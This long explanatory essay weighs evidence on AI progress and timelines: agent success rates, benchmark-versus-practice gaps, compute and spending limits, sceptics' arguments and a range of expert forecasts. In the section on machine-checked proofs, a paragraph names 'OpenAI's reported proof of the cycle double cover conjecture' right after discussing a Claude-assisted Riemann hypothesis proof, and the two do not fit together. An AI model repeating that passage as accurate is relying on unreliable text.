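OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports how often AI agents completed tasks on their own in real research work at the company. An agent is an AI system that can take a series of actions, such as editing files and running programs, to complete a task. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

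The agents' success rate depended heavily on the task. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments, and that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to fix. Fixing such mistakes can take more time than the agent saved.

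Use of agents has grown even faster than their success. The median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. In its September report, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures running time, about 25 hours of agent activity for every eight-hour human day, not how much research the agents completed. Running time would overstate R in the growth equation if agents spend much of it on failed attempts.

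#### Naam's objection

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks would have given task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. His OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. He also finds that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening.

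Part of the gap arises because METR measures its tasks by the time a generally skilled person needs, while a specialist who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. But a tenfold difference is too small to explain a 33-fold or 41-fold gap, and a constant difference in speed would not make the gap grow.

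OpenAI's published percentages show why the choice of success rate matters so much here. Treating the two groups as tasks of three and six hours and fitting the curve to them gives these very rough figures:

| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | About 54 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October | About 2 hours 20 minutes | About 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a rate of about one doubling every five months, which is close to METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon increased by only about a third. Success depended less on task length in October than in March, so agents could complete more long tasks while still failing many short ones. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two groups, but they agree with Naam's findings.

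The effect on research depends on how much time a failure wastes. If a researcher can see at once whether an agent's program works, a 50% success rate is very useful, because the researcher can discard the failures or ask the agent to try again. But if finding a hidden mistake takes as long as doing the task, even an 80% success rate may save little time. Naam's objection is therefore strongest for the parts of research that are hard to check.

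#### A direct test of AI research

METR has also tested whether agents can improve the training of a language model, the central step in the loop. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people around 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed, and that this work was worth about $2,500.

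Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each to spend on a run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 made a real gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement was at most $3,300, and above that people were better value. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the models' ideas usable, though many were not very original.

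These results probably understate what AI can now do, because companies have released stronger models since then. They still illustrate both halves of the growth condition. AI made a small improvement to the training of AI, but on a problem where people had already found most of the easy gains.

### Proofs beyond what people can read

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that AI can go beyond human reach when a computer can check its answers. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. It states that the zeta function, which is closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at points whose real part is one half, apart from a known set of simple exceptions.

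The reported proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI writes every step in a strict form, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms and earlier results. The first version had 17.4 million lines. At ten seconds a line, one person working full-time would need about 24 years to read it. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, which would take about five weeks to read at the same speed, though understanding them would take much longer.

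Nobody has to read every line to trust a proof like this. But the kernel doesn't check whether the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis. A mistake in the definition of the zeta function, for example, could turn the statement into a much easier claim. Mathematicians need to check the definitions and the final statement, make sure the proof adds no axioms of its own, and run the kernel independently. Lean's public library already includes a statement of the hypothesis, which makes these checks easier. Mowshowitz's newsletter is a second-hand account, and a result of this importance should count as established only once independent specialists have made these checks.

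If OpenAI's reported proof of the cycle double cover conjecture holds up, it will be a serious problem for the claim that machines can't go far beyond what their makers understand. People would know that the result is true even if no one could follow the whole argument, as with the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. But people designed the method behind that proof, whereas an AI system would have found much of the argument in this one.

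The result would be weaker evidence that AI can speed up its own development. Once a proof is in Lean, a computer can check it using little computing power, and a correct proof stays correct. An idea for a better AI model usually has to be tested by training one, and methods that help small models sometimes fail on large ones. A company with enough computing power for ten large trials a month can test only ten ideas at that scale, even if its AI systems propose a thousand. To make faster progress with the same computing power, the systems would have to be better than people at choosing which ten to try.

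## What else could delay human-level AI or superintelligence?

Human-level AI could take a long time even if it requires no new discoveries, because developers might run short of chips, electricity or money. They might also reach it and find that superintelligence is much harder, or that the world is slow to use either. People give all of these as reasons for long timelines, but only the shortage of resources would delay human-level AI itself.

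### Chips, power and money

The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Most of the growth came from higher spending. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 1.5-fold a year. Spending can't keep rising at that rate for long. If it did, the cost of a training run would go from $1 billion to about $500 billion in five years.

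*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of a leading training system at $22–28 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The last figure is implausible unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then. If spending stops rising, training compute will grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, which the post estimates at a factor of 1.4 a year.

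The difference is very large over a decade. Ten years of fivefold growth would multiply training compute by 5^10, or about 10 million. If growth fell to 1.4-fold after two years, the total would be

5² × 1.4⁸ ≈ 370.

How much this slowdown delays human-level AI depends on how much training compute is needed to reach it. If it needs only 20 times today's training compute, developers will have enough within two years with or without the slowdown. If it needs 1,000 times as much, the slowdown lengthens the wait from a little over four years to about 13. If it needs 10 million times as much, the wait grows from ten years to about 40.

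Commenters on the post think 1.4 is too low, because chip makers could accept smaller profits and factories could keep expanding. One estimates 1.56, which would give about 880 times today's compute after ten years, still far below 10 million times.

#### When the slowdown might start

The largest AI companies can outgrow the chip industry for a while by taking a bigger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's was growing about threefold. If these rates held and Anthropic matched OpenAI's, the two companies' joint share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years.

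After that they could grow only as fast as the world makes chips. To sustain fourfold growth, total spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even just doubling each year would take it to $16 trillion in 2031, well over a tenth of what the world economy now produces. Epoch AI concludes that spending could grow this fast only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise it expects slower progress, but no "wall", because even constant spending adds chips every year.

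Construction also takes longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data centre and four to five years to build an advanced chip factory. Each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year. On past trends, a company would own $1 trillion worth of compute around 2030, but these delays would push that back to about 2035. The estimate assumes investors wait to see the returns on one stage before they pay for the next. Some builders are also much faster than average. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

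Companies have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year and will reach nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a company would usually do better to start later with newer chips and methods.

None of this establishes a date for human-level AI or superintelligence. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still describes the growth in compute, power and cost as set to continue through 2030.

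#### Ord's forecast for 2027

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, expects progress to slow for another reason. In *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he predicts "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Reinforcement learning began as a small part of total training, so companies could increase it tenfold at little extra cost. Ord thought one more tenfold increase would make it as large as pre-training, and that companies could afford another after that. Any further increase would multiply the whole training budget. Companies can also let models work longer on each problem, but they pay for that every time someone uses the model.

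Ord also thinks the returns on scaling are poor. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving a model's error takes a million times as much compute. If growth in compute slowed to 1.4-fold a year, that increase would take about 41 years instead of nine.

Ord expected little slowing in 2026, so that year's rapid progress does not contradict him. But his argument concerns error, and small reductions in error have come with large gains in useful ability. Ord is also not far from the optimists. By July 2026 he thought transformative AI was likely about a decade away, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

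### Can better algorithms make up for slower growth in compute?

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply to Ord on LessWrong, puts this gain at about threefold a year. Even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy, better algorithms and cheaper chips would together multiply "effective compute" by 4.2 each year (3 × 1.4), or tenfold every 1.6 years.

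Much depends on whether algorithms would keep improving at that rate. The table compares three possible decades. The last column shows how many years the same progress would take at today's pace.

| What happens after two years | Training compute after ten years | Effective compute after ten years | Equivalent at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows | 10 million times | 580 billion times | 10 years |
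| Only compute slows | 370 times | 22 million times | About 6 years |
| Compute and algorithms slow in proportion | 370 times | 21,000 times | Under 4 years |

The bottom row follows from a model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that compute for experiments is what limits them. Algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth of that compute. If compute for experiments and for training grow together, the model implies that

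growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute.

Here γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, r measures how much algorithms improve as experimental compute grows, and the growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 1.4-fold, the horizon's growth rate would fall by about four-fifths, and a horizon that now doubles every four months would take 19 months to double.

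Whitfill and his colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending plans, which slow after about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. It would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than the trend suggests.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing language models that shared the same algorithms but had used different amounts of compute. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families they examined, although it levelled off slightly for the largest models. They do not consider this decisive. The result supports the claim that more compute gives longer horizons, but it doesn't test the most important assumption here, that algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows.

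METR found that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against a strict link between the two. This doesn't refute the model, because the company may have used more compute for experiments. In a variant of the model that includes researchers as well as compute, a rapid increase in AI researchers could keep algorithms improving after compute growth slowed.

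### Is intelligence a single scale?

Some sceptics accept that AI will match people at many tasks but deny that it can become superintelligent. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of WIRED magazine, made the best-known version of this argument in *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017). He objects to picturing intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, people higher up and machines about to climb past them. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He sees no way to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different things. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

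The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar objection. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* quotes him as saying that any intelligent system is good at solving some problems and not others. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney repeated the point in 2026. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes them as writing that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing".

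Superintelligence does not require a single scale of intelligence, though they are right that intelligence has many parts. A machine that scored higher than the best person on almost all of a thousand kinds of intellectual task would be superintelligent by the usual definition, and nobody would have to combine the scores or rank animals by intelligence. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, mentions a 2017 parody that used the same reasoning to argue that machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

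Alexander also argues that different abilities tend to rise together. He cites a study in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores, across subjects from grammar to programming. This is good evidence about the models in the study, but the pattern may weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Ord points out that this kind of training mainly improves the skills that companies can grade automatically and care enough about to train.

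Uneven progress could delay superintelligence, because its date depends on whichever important ability AI is slowest to master. If AI overtook the best programmers in 2027, the best lawyers in 2032 and the best managers in 2045, it would be superhuman in at least one of these fields for 18 years before it was superhuman in all three.

#### Trade-offs and limits

Kelly adds that no design can be best at everything, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialised ones. That may be true of contests between machines, but a general AI could play worse chess than a dedicated chess program and still beat every person.

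He also argues that intelligence must have a limit, since he knows of no infinite physical quantity, and asks why the limit could not be at or just above the human level. For some tasks it could be, since nobody can improve on perfect play at noughts and crosses, and no amount of intelligence will predict the toss of a fair coin. But chess and Go programs already play far better than any person. The human brain also has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, whereas the largest AI data centres use nearly a gigawatt, about 50 million times as much. More power does not guarantee more intelligence, but it would be a coincidence if the limits on brains were also the limits on intelligence.

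### Experiments take time

Kelly's best argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. To find out how cells age, biologists have to grow cells and wait. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would still need a particle collider to learn about new particles. Simulations help, but someone has to check them against the real world, and that takes time.

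This is a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine, even with superintelligent help. It is less of an obstacle to AI research, where most experiments run on computers. Those experiments still need chips, so some economists and forecasters doubt that AI could improve itself to superintelligence through better software alone.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, is one of the best-known doubters of a software-only explosion, in which AI systems would improve their own algorithms faster and faster while the stock of chips stayed about the same. Erdil expects a shortage of compute for experiments to slow this down, however many AI researchers a company can run. He thinks large gains also need more hardware, more data and wide use of AI across the economy, all of which take time.

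In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson argues that this dispute depends on whether improvements discovered on small models also work on large ones. If the most important improvements do not, the number of chips determines how fast AI advances.

Erdil's objection applies to what happens after AI can do research well, so someone could accept it and still expect human-level AI by 2030. Erdil himself is more cautious, and in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) he gives a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, meaning every job a person can do from a computer at home. He notes that most people would consider this early, and that economists such as William Nordhaus think transformative AI might be more than 100 years away.

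### How quickly could the effects spread?

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, is the main statement of the view that AI will change the world gradually. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, adopting them and slowly reorganising work around them. They argue that rapid progress in methods does little to speed up the later stages, and they expect the full economic effects to take decades.

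They think the wait will be longest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own tests but missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is of little use for an early warning. Hospitals have good reason to test such products slowly, and a more capable AI would have to go through the same trials.

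In reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to get round the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A superintelligent system might, for example, design products that companies could adopt with much less reorganisation, or run new companies instead of waiting for old ones to adapt, but it could not make a five-year medical trial finish in a month.

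The two groups later found that they disagreed less than it seemed. In a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine in November 2025, they agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and adopted soon. Much of their dispute is therefore about when such a system will exist, which cannot be determined from slow adoption.

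Slow adoption could delay human-level AI or superintelligence by leaving AI companies without the revenue to pay for more compute. So far, businesses have bought AI very quickly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, though revenue doesn't measure how much more customers produce with AI.

### Low starting odds

A more general argument is that extraordinary events are rare, so anyone who predicts one should start from low odds and demand strong evidence. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams includes this argument in what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He reserves the term for people who accept that AI is improving rapidly and do not assume that human abilities are beyond machines, and he counts Pinker and Narayanan among them. These sceptics doubt the combination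 of claims that AI will automate AI research within a few years, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world soon afterwards.

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence a low starting point requires:

new odds = starting odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true.

Suppose a sceptic counts two comparable transformations in the past 10,000 years, the start of farming and the industrial revolution. That is two in 1,000 decades, so the starting odds that another begins in a given decade are 1 to 499. To raise the chance to 50%, the sceptic would need evidence that is about 500 times as likely to appear if the transformation is coming as if it isn't.

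The answer depends heavily on which past cases one chooses. Someone who looks at the past ten years of AI, in which models have repeatedly gained abilities that many experts thought were far off, will start from much higher odds. There is also a lot of evidence to weigh. Williams mentions METR's time horizons and the thousands of previously unknown software faults that AI systems found in 2026. He also reports that others have independently verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic announced in November.

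A forecast that combines several claims deserves extra caution, because all of them have to be true. If each of the three claims had a 60% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 22%. That is a reason to doubt the forecast as a whole, but the chance of the first claim, automated AI research, would still be 60%.

Williams concedes that he knows of no decisive argument against the fast view. He thinks the sceptics' arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and the effects more gradual than the optimists expect. The strongest of these arguments are not objections to the direction in which AI is heading. A low prior probability can justify doubt about a transformation by 2030, but it is no reason to expect one in 2100 rather than 2040.

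## How do sceptical dates compare with surveys, forecasting platforms and models?

Several well-known sceptics give earlier dates than the typical AI researcher surveyed. Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. A year earlier, LeCun had written of "several years if not a decade", though he allowed for much longer. Both estimates imply the mid-2030s, while the latest large survey of AI researchers has a median of 2042. They count as sceptics because they disagree with the AI companies and with forecasters who expect runaway progress in 2027. Only a few sceptics, such as Brooks and Walsh, give later dates than the typical survey answer.

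The table lists recent forecasts in order of date. The 2042 figure comes from AI Impacts, which asked 1,580 researchers in December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives dates from the panel and from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. Metaculus is a website where volunteers make forecasts and earn scores for accuracy, and its dates come from its question list of July 2026. For sceptics who gave a number of years rather than a date, the table adds that number to the year of their forecast.

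| What is forecast | Who forecasts | Date asked | Median or stated date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus, about 1,800 people | July 2026 | August 2028 | None |
| AGI, at the level of a well-trained person | Cybernews poll, 103 researchers | October 2026 | 2029 to 2031 | None |
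| "General" AI, including robotics | Metaculus, about 1,900 people | July 2026 | October 2032 | None |
| AGI | Karpathy | October 2025 | About 2035 | None |
| Transformative AI | Ord | July 2026 | About 2036 | None |
| HLMI | AI Impacts, fourth survey | December 2024 | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Automation of all remote work | Erdil | 2025 | About 2045 | None |
| AGI, in mainly non-physical occupations | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 | Arrival before 2100 |
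| AGI, in mainly non-physical occupations | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 | Arrival before 2100 |
| Machines that match people | Walsh | 2018 | 2068 or later | None |
| Automation of every occupation | AI Impacts, fourth survey | December 2024 | 2098 | None |
| Human-level intelligence | Brooks | 2018 | Hundreds of years away | None |

The Cybernews row is calculated from Playtech's breakdown of the answers. About 47% of respondents thought AGI already existed or would arrive within two years, and 66% thought it already existed or would arrive within five, so the median answer is between three and five years.

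### Different targets

The rows do not form a single scale, because the forecasters are predicting different things. Even the two Metaculus questions set different tests. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a fairly easy conversation test, solve puzzles about what pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American school exam and learn an old Atari game. A system could do all this and still be unable to do most jobs. The harder question requires a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose the machine, expert-level answers in many subjects, good programming, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. Its forecast date is about four years later.

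Forecasts also give earlier dates when they set a lower standard of quality. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from real occupations, all of which a language model could in principle do. Experienced workers judged the results, and work of barely acceptable quality counted as a success. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most such tasks with 88–97% success by 2030. Someone can accept this forecast and still expect HLMI in 2042 or later, because HLMI has to do every task better than people.

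In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task, and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. The 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, were only ten years apart. Machines that can do every task can also do every job made up of those tasks, so a sceptic who quotes 2116 (or the newer 2098) should explain why that answer is better than 2047.

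Researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% said it does, although everyone had the same definition and could use much the same systems. Only 5.9% said superintelligence already exists, and 12.7% thought it was more than 25 years away. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when most of its panellists will agree that AGI exists, so it doesn't have to choose a test in advance. The resulting date could be later than when the ability first appears, because people may take time to agree.

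### Conditions, wording and samples

The institute's 2050 also has a condition attached. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if it does. The overall chance by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or 40%. The median without the condition must therefore be later than 2050. AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042, so the two groups are further apart than the eight years between their published dates.

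The 40% is only approximate because it is the product of two group medians, which can differ from the median of the panellists' individual products. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 30%, 90% and 50% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are about 29%, 72% and 25%, with a median of 29%.

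Sarma and colleagues estimate that a question's wording can shift the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, for example, asking for years instead of probabilities produced a much earlier date for HLMI. A shift of 10 to 15 years is larger than the gap between 2042 and 2050, so nobody can tell from those two dates alone which group is more sceptical.

The people who analyse a survey also have to make choices. Each respondent to AI Impacts' surveys gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must choose how to fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and how to combine the curves. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 90%, 40% and 40% chance by 2045. Averaging these probabilities gives 57%, which puts the group's median before 2045,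 even though two of the three researchers have medians after it. These choices matter because individual respondents disagreed a lot, as AI Impacts said of the 2023 survey.

The results also depend on who makes the forecasts. For the fourth survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and some of those did not belong in the sample. According to Portfolio, the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and the AI Futures forecasts come from a handful of people who specialise in the subject.

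The survey's answers were also nearly two years old when they came out. Respondents had seen the first reasoning systems but not the results of 2025 and 2026. The HLMI median was 2061 in the first survey, in 2016, and about 2060 in the second, in 2022. It then fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. A 2026 survey might give an even earlier date, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expected a long wait when it answered in spring 2026.

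### How Cotra turned computation into a date

Some forecasters build a model from trends they can measure instead of asking people for a date. Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors was for years the best-known example. The evolution anchor was only one of its six estimates of how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Cotra went from these estimates to a date in five steps:

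1. She estimated how much computing a human brain does. Her central figure was about 10^15 FLOP per second.
2. She used this to estimate the computation needed for training with the methods of 2020. A childhood and early adulthood last about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^24 FLOP for her lowest anchor. Others assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain and vary how much practice it needs. She gave each anchor a weight and kept back 10% in case none of them was enough.
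3. She lowered the requirement over time, because researchers find algorithms that get the same result with less computation.
4. She projected how much computation the best-funded project could buy each year, from the price of chips and how much a company or government would be willing to spend.
5. For each year, she added up the probability of all the requirements that this project could afford. Her median was the year in which the total passed 50%.

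The median came out in the early 2050s. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040.

A simplified example shows how much the third step matters. Suppose training needs 10 billion times as much computation as the best-funded project could buy in 2020, or about 33 doublings. If spending doubles every two years and the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half, the two together provide 0.9 doublings a year, and improvements in algorithms have to supply the rest.

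| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 27 | 2047 |
| 16 months | 20 | 2040 |
| 7.6 months (a threefold gain each year) | 13 | 2033 |

Cotra assumed a halving time of roughly two to three years. The 16-month figure comes from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much less computation it took to match an image-recognition network from 2012. The last row uses the threefold annual gain estimated in the LessWrong reply to Ord.

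In 2026 Scott Alexander looked back at the report on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and concluded that Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress was far too low and that everything else was more or less right. In the comments he defended her choice because Hernandez and Brown's study was the only one available at the time. She had rounded its figure down, but he thought the forecast would have been much too late even if she had rounded it up. The same is true in the example above, where replacing three years with 16 months removes only about half of the delay.

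A commenter suspected a different cause: if Cotra had started with faster algorithmic progress, social pressure might have led her to adjust other numbers until the date looked reasonable again. He pointed out that her 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress, so there had been other ways to get an earlier date. Alexander looked into this suspicion and became less convinced of it. The suspicion is hard to test, but the commenter is right that a model with many adjustable numbers can produce a wide range of dates, including the one its author already had in mind.

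Cotra's method gives the date when a large enough training run becomes affordable. Treating this as the date of transformative AI assumes that researchers will have found suitable algorithms, data and training tasks by then. A sceptic such as Brooks could accept every number in the model and still reject the date because he rejects that assumption. In the model, faster algorithmic progress means getting the same result with less computation, which doesn't cover the case where the result can't be reached at all without a principle that is still missing.

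### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times, and people often misread the changes because the group forecasts more than one milestone:

- An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers without AI.
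- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

The group became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because superintelligence can't arrive before today but could arrive after a very long delay. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, was 2030. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped with the original forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

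The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published on 31 December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

By April 2026 they had moved earlier again, for several reasons given in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's time horizons were doubling faster than the group had assumed, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. He lowered the requirement he had set for an automated coder, from completing tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, to completing tasks that take one year.

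| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before the METR report | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Readers can judge how far someone's view moved only by comparing rows with the same milestone. Comparing the April date for an automated coder with the November date for a SAR would understate the change, because a SAR is harder to build.

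#### The August method

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates only slightly earlier but changed their method. They had come to distrust time horizons as the main guide, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. They now preferred to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the method, uplift − 1 (the gain above normal speed) doubles at regular intervals.

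Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift is 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder requires an uplift of 20. The gain must therefore double log₂(19), or about 4.2, times to grow from 1 to 19. At five months per doubling, that would take 21 months, until about May 2028. The result depends a good deal on the starting uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on an earlier METR study of programmers. From there, the gain would take until about spring 2030 to grow from 0.04 to 19.

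The group also decided to assume in its forecasts that progress would be as fast as technically feasible. Before that, some members had allowed for regulation or other deliberate delays and others had not. The August dates are therefore not quite comparable with the April ones, and none of the later forecasts allows for a pause. Halstead, who gave his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60% to allow for unforeseen problems.

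#### The November change

The METR report on Anthropic caused the largest revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that progress was already about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. All the authors now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

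One of their methods assumes that research taste, the ability to choose promising research ideas, keeps improving at its recent rate. It gives a SAR in July or September 2027, even with no further acceleration. Another extends the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report and gives mid-2028. They also reran the full model and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median SAR date in those runs was February 2027. This date depends heavily on METR's estimate. The model had given a 1.7-fold speed-up by then a very low probability, and only its fastest runs reached it, so if METR's estimate is too high, they kept the wrong runs. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates became later.

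The authors published the post quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusion. They could not establish why the earlier model had been wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had built something close to one by the end of 2028, assuming no one acts to slow progress.

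### Which disagreements are real?

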